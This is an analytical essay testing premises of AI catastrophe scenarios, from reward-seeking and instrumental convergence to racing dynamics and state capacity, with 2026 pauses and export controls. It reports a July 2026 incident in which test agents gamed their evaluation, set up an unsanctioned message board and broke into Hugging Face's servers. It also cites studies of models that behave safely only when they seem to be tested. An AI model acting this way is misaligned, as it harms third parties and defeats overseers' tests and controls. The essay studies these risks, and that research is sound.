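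The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One course project on one model cannot overturn the original finding, but it does show that the claim that training makes models seek reward is falsifiable. The charge of unfalsifiability has more force against the broader thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not specify which strange preferences to look for.

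Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for what makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 10,000 training attempts all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn credit 10,000 times. If developers spread the attempts over 1,000 environments, the trick can earn credit about ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn it 10,000 times. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

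The framework makes broad aims more plausible by giving a reason why training might favour them over a collection of narrow habits. But a trait that works across environments need not be dangerous; honest effort also does, at least where graders can recognise it. The framework also describes how common a trait becomes, not whether a reward-seeking system would want lasting power, cooperate with its copies or defeat anyone.

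Other evidence on how long such tendencies last is mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to appear safe only in situations resembling a test. Some of the shortcuts they learned spread through further training or became harder to remove. By contrast, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies how agents that work alone for long periods can gradually move away from the goals people gave them. Drift is a problem for companies that want their agents to stay on task, but also for takeover scenarios, because an AI that cannot keep its assigned goal may not keep a secret one for years either.

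### From aims to power-seeking

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that an AI with nearly any aim would want power. An AI that plans well will notice that it cannot achieve its aim if it is switched off, and that its current aim will probably go unachieved if people change it. It will also notice that more money, computing power and access raise its chance of success, and that people who might interfere lower it.

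A small example shows why the argument seems to cover almost every aim. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its aim is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is better for nine aims out of ten. If staying on opens up 99 outcomes, it is better for 99 aims out of 100.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that all aims are equally likely. Developers do not choose an AI's aims at random, and they can train specifically for a willingness to accept shutdown. The argument also holds only if the AI cares about what happens well into the future, wants more than people would readily give it, and expects a bid for power to succeed, since an AI that expects to lose has reason to behave.

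Reward-seekers may fail some of these conditions. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current episode, the task it is doing now. Resources that would only help it next year are of little use to it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that many unintended aims may take few resources to satisfy. Developers could then give an AI what it wants in return for safe behaviour, so it would have less to gain from disempowering them.

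The same research group gives the main reason to doubt that this would be enough. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a single copy might take up an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through shared memory. The goal would need to arise only once, but the other copies would also have to adopt it, so this route to power-seeking depends heavily on how copies of a model treat one another.

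### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides unusually detailed evidence on that question. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents in parallel through a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program by exploiting one specified flaw, without contact with the others. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

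Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the episode for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

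The agents' written reasoning shows that they had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about this scorer on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers.

This looks like power-seeking as a means to an end. Nobody asked the agents to break into another company's servers, and many wrote that doing so was outside their task. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. However, the access served the narrow purpose of passing a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from humans, as opposed to automated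 checks. The inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident does not show whether such aims lead to a bid for lasting control.

The standard argument from instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will try to keep itself running, but a number of agents in the record volunteered for experiments that could easily end their own runs. In one case, a coordinating agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some volunteers had concluded that their own tasks were already lost, so they were giving up very little. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others wrote about helping their "peers". If copies share an aim, the survival of any single copy matters less, and switching one off achieves less than Bostrom's argument about self-preservation suggests.

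The incident supports the claim that copies act together more than it supports any other part of the agency premise. About 95 percent of the participants were instances of one research model. New arrivals often understood very terse messages at once, possibly because they were copies of the writer. When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 percent of them joined the attack. The investigators noticed no free-riding. A handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

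Even so, the agents acted more like an organisation than a single mind. A coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and recruiters pressured reluctant volunteers. Agents overwrote one another's work and complained about it. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Late in the episode, some began signing messages cryptographically because any agent could post under another's name. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

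The agents also had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since they faced the same test and the same scorer. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. Copies doing unrelated jobs for different companies might have much less in common. About 5 percent of the participants were instances of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is slight evidence that different models can cooperate, though both came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the record, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

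Sam (2026) notes in the sceptical newsletter *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* that people read such incidents either as slapdash security at the AI companies or as a sign that the companies are losing control of their models. The two readings are compatible. Poor security explains why the agents could communicate and reach the internet, but not why hundreds of them used that freedom to attack a third party.

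### Intelligence and power

A system with dangerous aims and loyal copies could still fail to achieve those aims. Bostrom's scenario rules this out by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent system can use its intelligence to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption. They argue that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe theirs to tools and accumulated knowledge. Human power has grown enormously since the Stone Age, although human brains have changed little.

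Many social scientists would add organisation and position to the list. A mediocre finance minister can move far more money than the country's best economist, because banks, officials and courts treat the minister's signature as binding. On this view, an AI that outthinks everyone still has to get people to obey it.

Defenders of the takeover scenario can accept most of this. Tools and organisations are products of intelligence, and a system that can invent things and run thousands of copies of itself could build its own. Position is harder to build because other people grant it, but they may do so willingly, as officials do in *AI 2027*. The two sides mainly disagree about how quickly intelligence can produce the other sources of power, and how much of that depends on human consent.

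In computer networks it may depend very little on consent. A ministry's staff know who the minister is, but a server usually accepts anyone with the right password, so a skilled intruder can gain a position that nobody meant to give. The agents in the July incident got deep into Hugging Face's systems less than three days after setting up their main message board. They got in through skill, the organisation they had improvised, and the computing time and network connections OpenAI had given them.

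The agents did not gain power over the people who could take this access away. Many of them, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and at least one of them found that its password no longer worked and posted a note to tell the others. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, although OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its infrastructure in the following days. Intelligence and organisation therefore gave the agents access to machines, but it remains unclear whether they would also bring control over institutions.

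It also matters for the middle stage of the continuum, where Microsoft sits. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get only one try, because a method that works on a weak AI must also work the first time on one that could kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues reply that people can use the middle stage to find and fix problems, as they did with cars and planes.

Part of that happened in this case. Agents gained administrator access to the software store in late June and were leaving messages there. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, fixed the vulnerability and wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were communicating through the store again, in a different way. The problem was visible and the damage was recoverable, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but OpenAI's fix had not changed the agents' behaviour.

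Changing the behaviour may be harder. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach a reward-seeking model to update its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that it behaves well when it expects grading. That would weaken the comparison with cars, which do not recognise a crash test and change their behaviour. One of the METR investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

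## The premise that competition leaves no room for restraint

A warning shot helps only if somebody can slow down in response. Many catastrophe scenarios assume that nobody can, because anyone who slows down will lose to a rival who doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this premise to the use of AI. They expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investments and supply chains, so a company that keeps strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could also fall behind.

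Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a race to build the most advanced AI. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to suspend Agent-4, the Chinese project is two months behind, and a pause "could hand the AI lead to China". American diplomats have already considered a treaty and know that large data centres are hard to hide. China has good reason to want a treaty, since it has 10 percent of the world's computing power and American companies have 70 percent. Its overtures "lead nowhere", and the story explains only briefly that American officials would rather extend their lead.

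The weak version of the premise, which hardly anyone denies, is that holding back puts a competitor at some disadvantage. The strong version is that the disadvantage is so large that nobody who holds back remains a serious competitor. The strong version usually needs the further assumption that nobody sets common rules. An airline, for example, could save money by skipping maintenance, but regulators would ground its planes, so its rivals can maintain theirs without losing the market.

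### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
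4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners.

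Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of ε, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), which is the equilibrium level of safety. If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

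With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80 percent.

The results change when teams know more. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
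| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it will probably lose if it is careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up, and the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

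There are exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity is low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can also reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

The model contradicts the strong version of the premise, although it is often used as a warning about races. In the table's top left cell, two bitter rivals take every precaution without any agreement. Whether competition leaves room for restraint depends on the number of teams, their enmity, what they know and how much they gain by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams, and note that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium.

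The model assumes, pessimistically, that the race happens once, that the winner takes everything, and that precautions never save time by preventing an accident. It also assumes, optimistically, that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formulas predict.

In 2013 the model's authors thought that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores and compare themselves with one another, so they are closer to the model's public case, which is more dangerous. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up by the AI Futures Project to its own *AI 2027*, also makes the race tighter by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind.

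### Which game the rivals are playing

A simpler example shows how much depends on the danger that rivals share. Two sides each choose to be careful or to rush, and the invented numbers show what one side gets:

| Own choice | Other side is careful | Other side rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, if the shared danger is small | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, if the shared danger is large | 2 | 1 |

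If the shared danger is small, each side does better by rushing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side rushes. Both sides therefore rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and most talk of an AI race assumes something like it.

Now suppose a side that rushes alone might cause a disaster for everyone, which cuts the payoff from rushing alone to 2. Being careful becomes the best response to a careful rival, but rushing is still the best response to one that rushes. If the other side is careful with probability p, being careful is worth 3p on average and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so being careful is better when p is above 50 percent. The danger would presumably also lower the payoff when both sides rush. If that payoff fell from 1 to 0.5,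 being careful would be better when p was above one third.

Game theorists call this second case an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. Inspections, public promises and visible delays can change the outcome here, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma played once they can do so only if they also change the payoffs.

People who expect a takeover should think the second game is the real one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, winning leads to extinction, which is far worse than anything careful rivals would get. The officials rush because they believe they are playing the first game. According to the story's summary, the decision-makers also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down, so their personal payoffs may differ from their country's. The catastrophe therefore requires both a rival close behind and leaders who misjudge the danger or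 put themselves first.

### What rivalry between states looks like

Realism is the school of thought in international relations closest to the premise. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states, so each must look after its own security. John Mearsheimer, whose offensive realism is the harshest version, argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get because states can never be sure of one another's intentions.

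Other scholars accept the starting point but not the conclusion. Robert Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. He argued that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Robert Keohane argued that institutions help rivals cooperate by providing information and giving them more to lose by cheating. Alexander Wendt stressed what states believe about each other, noting that 500 British nuclear weapons are less threatening to the United States than five North Korean ones.

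AI looks bad by Jervis's standards, because people can use the same model to find flaws and either fix or exploit them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Some analysts fear that a country could use AI to locate an enemy's submarines and so destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less than the race scenarios assume.

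States have also raced against rivals they wrongly believed were ahead. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went ahead with a large missile build-up.

Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in talk of an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but American efforts to win might provoke it to start. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose such a race, that it could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of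 the AI. They want the United States to improve safety on its own and with others.

A realist would reply that the rivalry existed before people began talking about it. China may be holding back because it lacks chips, and it could change its mind once it has them. A rival's intentions can change within months, and a country that has fallen behind may need years to catch up. Governments can also underestimate a rival. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

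The history of arms control offers evidence for and against this premise. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had strict inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. So rivals can hold back for decades when they can check on each other, but not necessarily permanently. A slowdown meant to give safety researchers ten more years might not need to last longer than that treaty did.

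Realism also doesn't automatically favour racing. A state that cares above all about its survival has no reason to hurry towards a machine that nobody can control. Realists who recommend a race must think that the danger of losing control is small, or that coming second is even worse.

### Whether a few leaders could agree

If only a few people control the leading companies and states, they might make a deal. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks why a few dozen people at the top would compete so hard that they all lose power. Governments can regulate companies, only a few states are in the lead, and AI could help the parties reach a deal. He therefore thinks coordination "seems easy" if developers have solved alignment and leaders have honest AI advisers.

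Davidson also thinks that the leaders are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be stable. If each side in the first game above answers a single rush by rushing in every later round, a side that rushes gets 4 once and then 1 per round, while a side that stays careful gets 3 every round. Staying careful is better if the chance of another round is always above one third. The repeated game fits trade disputes or troop numbers, but a race to superintelligence may have no next round if the winner gains a decisive advantage. It fits gradual disempowerment better, since leaders there would have years to respond to one another.

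Davidson then lists reasons he might be wrong. The elite may number in the hundreds, and its members may refuse deals with people they consider wicked. Checking another country's AI could require access to all its training data and code, which the country would refuse for fear of leaks. He still expects power to be concentrated enough to make agreement easier. He estimates that a catastrophe in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

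Jan Kulveit replied that states and large corporations don't really have "dozens of people controlling" them. He argued that the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution, much as British officials act in the name of a king who has little say. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. That weakens the comparison as an example of gradual change, but Kulveit's point about nominal leaders still holds. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

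Another co-author suggested instead that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Once some accept, others need short-term power to keep up. Even leaders who want to cooperate must agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so. Davidson's argument is stronger against extinction, which no leader would want, than against a slow loss of influence that mostly harms later generations. A deal among so few people could also itself be a form of power concentration.

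### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the premise. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that by August OpenAI had given details of a two-week training pause and tighter security after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause followed a security failure, so poor precautions also slowed OpenAI down. This counts against the racing model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down.

Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. If the strong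 version of the premise were true, we would not expect a company in a close race to do this voluntarily.

But the delay may achieve very little, because most research can probably continue while a single training run waits. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay in which Amodei announced the delay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

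Amodei has also proposed that companies wait before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) found a similar problem with this proposal in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's plans to driving a little more slowly through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

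Gould and Bostock's estimates come from a model with debatable inputs, but even doubling them would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. They also measure what the world gains, which can be far less than what a company gives up. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This is close to the public case in the racing model, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The evidence so far fits a moderate version of the premise, in which companies can hold back alone, but probably for weeks or months rather than years.

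That would be enough if making AI safe took only a few months. Lifland thinks it will take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate with China, resuming only if China seems determined to race regardless. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. They disagree less about how competition works than about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether China would accept an agreement.

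Many people inside the companies want a way to slow down together. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. People in an assurance game would behave this way, because they won't move first but want proof that others would move with them. Calling for coordination could also be an easy way to look responsible. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, loosely modelled on the missile treaties. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

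Verification would help separate the two. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's proposed pause would depend on both the United States and China taking part. No company or government has yet matched a rival's delay under inspection, so the pauses of 2026 show that restraint is possible but not that rivals will follow.

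## Two opposite premises about the strength of states

Companies that don't trust their rivals to slow down might still slow down if a government required all of them to. Catastrophe scenarios usually assume that governments won't manage this because they are too slow or know too little. Yet some of the same scenarios later depend on governments being able to run a national AI project, watch the whole population and stop a revolt before it starts.

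Kulveit and colleagues make both assumptions. In a passage headed "Governance Gaps", they write that AI development may "significantly outstrip the adaptive capacity of regulatory institutions" and that AI systems "currently operate in a regulatory vacuum". Later, discussing police, intelligence services and armies, they suggest that a state with advanced AI "might be able to predict and shut down civil unrest" before the unrest puts any real pressure on institutions. They also expect AI administrators to "deploy new regulations almost instantly", which would seem to close the regulatory gap they described earlier. The two endings of *AI 2027* similarly mix weak and strong government.

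The two assumptions are compatible if they apply to different times. Regulators may be slow today, and AI may make them fast later. But then regulators have to stay slow until the economy depends on AI, because a state that could write and enforce rules instantly could also tax AI labour or protect human jobs, if it wanted to. The assumptions could also hold at the same time if regulation and coercion require different abilities.

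### Command and reach

In a 1984 essay, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. State capacity mostly means infrastructural power, so a king who can execute any of his subjects but cannot count them has very little capacity despite his great despotic power.

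History offers examples of each combination:

| Power to command | Reach into society | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | France around 1050. The king controlled little beyond the area around Paris and had to bargain with nobles who had armies of their own. |
| High | Low | China around 1850. The emperor could have an official executed, but one magistrate typically had to govern more than 200,000 people. |
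| Low | High | Sweden today. Employers report almost everyone's wages to the tax agency, but the government needs parliament's consent to raise taxes. |
| High | High | The Soviet Union under Stalin. The leadership answered to no voters or courts and had party members in workplaces across the country. |

A state with great reach may use it effectively for one purpose and poorly for another. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and even more informants. East Germany also had some of the worst air pollution in Europe, and from 1982 it kept environmental data secret. The state had the authority to clean up its factories, but it also owned them and set their production targets, so strict pollution rules would have interfered with its own plans. A government running a national AI project would have a similar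 conflict of interest if the project's safety staff asked for a pause.

The Stasi's surveillance did not prevent a revolt in East Germany. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces sent to stop them did not shoot. Identifying dissidents is not enough if the security forces hold back. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people in those forces too, which would answer this objection. But their premise then requires automated force as well as automated surveillance, which is a considerably stronger claim.

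The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to the opposite case, an agency that regulated well with little coercion. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. She had the legal power to hold up the drug and the expertise to see what was missing. The FDA's enforcement was weaker. The company had already given American doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for what it called research, and some of the women who took them had babies with the same defects.

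### What the measurements show

Political scientists have found state capacity hard to measure, partly because it has several components. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman distinguish the capacity to raise revenue, to coerce and to administer. Tax revenue is relatively easy to count, but it depends on what voters want as well as what officials can do. Denmark collects a much larger share of national income in taxes than the United States, mainly because Danes have chosen a larger welfare state.

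The economist Alberto Chong and three co-authors tested administration more directly. They posted ten letters to invented business addresses in each of 159 countries, all of which had agreed to return undeliverable mail. All ten came back from 21 countries, including Canada and Norway but also Algeria and Uruguay. None came back from 16 countries, including Russia, which has strong security services. A post office is a poor guide to how well a government would regulate AI, but the result suggests that a state that is strong at coercion can still be weak at everyday administration.

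A scenario that refers only to "the state" leaves out these differences, which affect each family of scenarios differently. Takeover depends mostly on the few countries where companies build the most advanced models, above all the United States and China. Misuse depends more on the weakest state where an attacker can work, because a pathogen released in a country with poor health services can spread to one with good ones. In gradual disempowerment, a state that can protect human jobs might preserve its citizens' influence longer than its neighbours, unless doing so makes it lose out to competitors.

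Rich countries also differ in their progress on AI. LawAI describes the mandate of Germany's new AI security institute as unsettled. The government's original decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, but an official has since suggested that the institute's role will be broader.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government tested its power over AI in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

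According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

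A state that can withdraw a product worldwide with one letter is not simply too slow to regulate. In Mann's terms this was mainly an act of command, because the government held no hearing and consulted nobody outside government. The order affected so many people because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and carried out the order itself. The same order would have achieved much less against a model whose weights anyone could download. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

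The government's legal power was also less secure than the result suggests. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the order in detail:

1. American export rules let the Commerce Department notify a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export.
2. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreign nationals from everywhere.
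3. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or its source code.
4. The department might reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers and so copy some of its abilities. But its existing rules do not treat merely potential access as a release.

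The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". One company sued on 23 June, but the order had already worked because Anthropic complied while disagreeing. A government can probably act on doubtful authority for a few weeks if the target obeys. A slowdown lasting years would give companies far more time and reason to fight it in court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models with published weights.

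The order also influenced OpenAI, which had not received it. On 26 June the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July it got approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls this a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank FAI, reaches much the same conclusion.

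Companies may cooperate for commercial advantage as well as from fear of punishment. The executive order lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, without defining who qualifies or how long the privilege lasts. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest companies could use such an arrangement to entrench their position. If so, the government appears strong partly because companies benefit from cooperating, and they might resist a demand that threatened their business.

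### Who understands the models

A government needs less expertise to stop a model than to judge whether it should. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a government official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems had led to the export controls. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Since the government has not published its evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it correctly identified a danger or overreacted.

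The executive order assigns the assessment of models' hacking abilities to the National Security Agency, which has extensive relevant experience. The civilian side looks weaker. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assesses the safety of new AI products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it tiny and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about its independence.

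The government may be checking AI models for the wrong thing. A test of hacking ability can show how much damage a model could do, but not whether it has aims its developers did not intend. The White House's testing framework might cover both. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the White House completed the framework around the start of August but has not published it, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about its contents, participants and legal basis. The administration then refused to produce key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has good reasons to keep some tests secret, since companies could train their models to pass them, but those reasons don't explain why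 it should hide its legal authority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests that companies run or buy from vendors they choose. Even a regulator with strong legal powers can, if it depends on these tests, miss a problem that the company missed or preferred not to look for.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this weakness could become permanent. Officials move money and analysts from prevention to visible crises, and they hand more decisions to AI. Specialists in long-term risks leave because managers keep interrupting their work. Eventually, rebuilding human expertise costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, this happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt measures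 such as registers that help people contest AI decisions.

Those dates come from Sahoo's equations, not from data on real governments. Crises can also build capacity. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress strengthened the FDA in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Sahoo would need to show why AI crises will drain expertise when some earlier crises increased it.

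### State laws and Chinese export controls

American states have moved more slowly than the Commerce Department but have put their rules into law. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe these duties for large AI developers:

| State | Law takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
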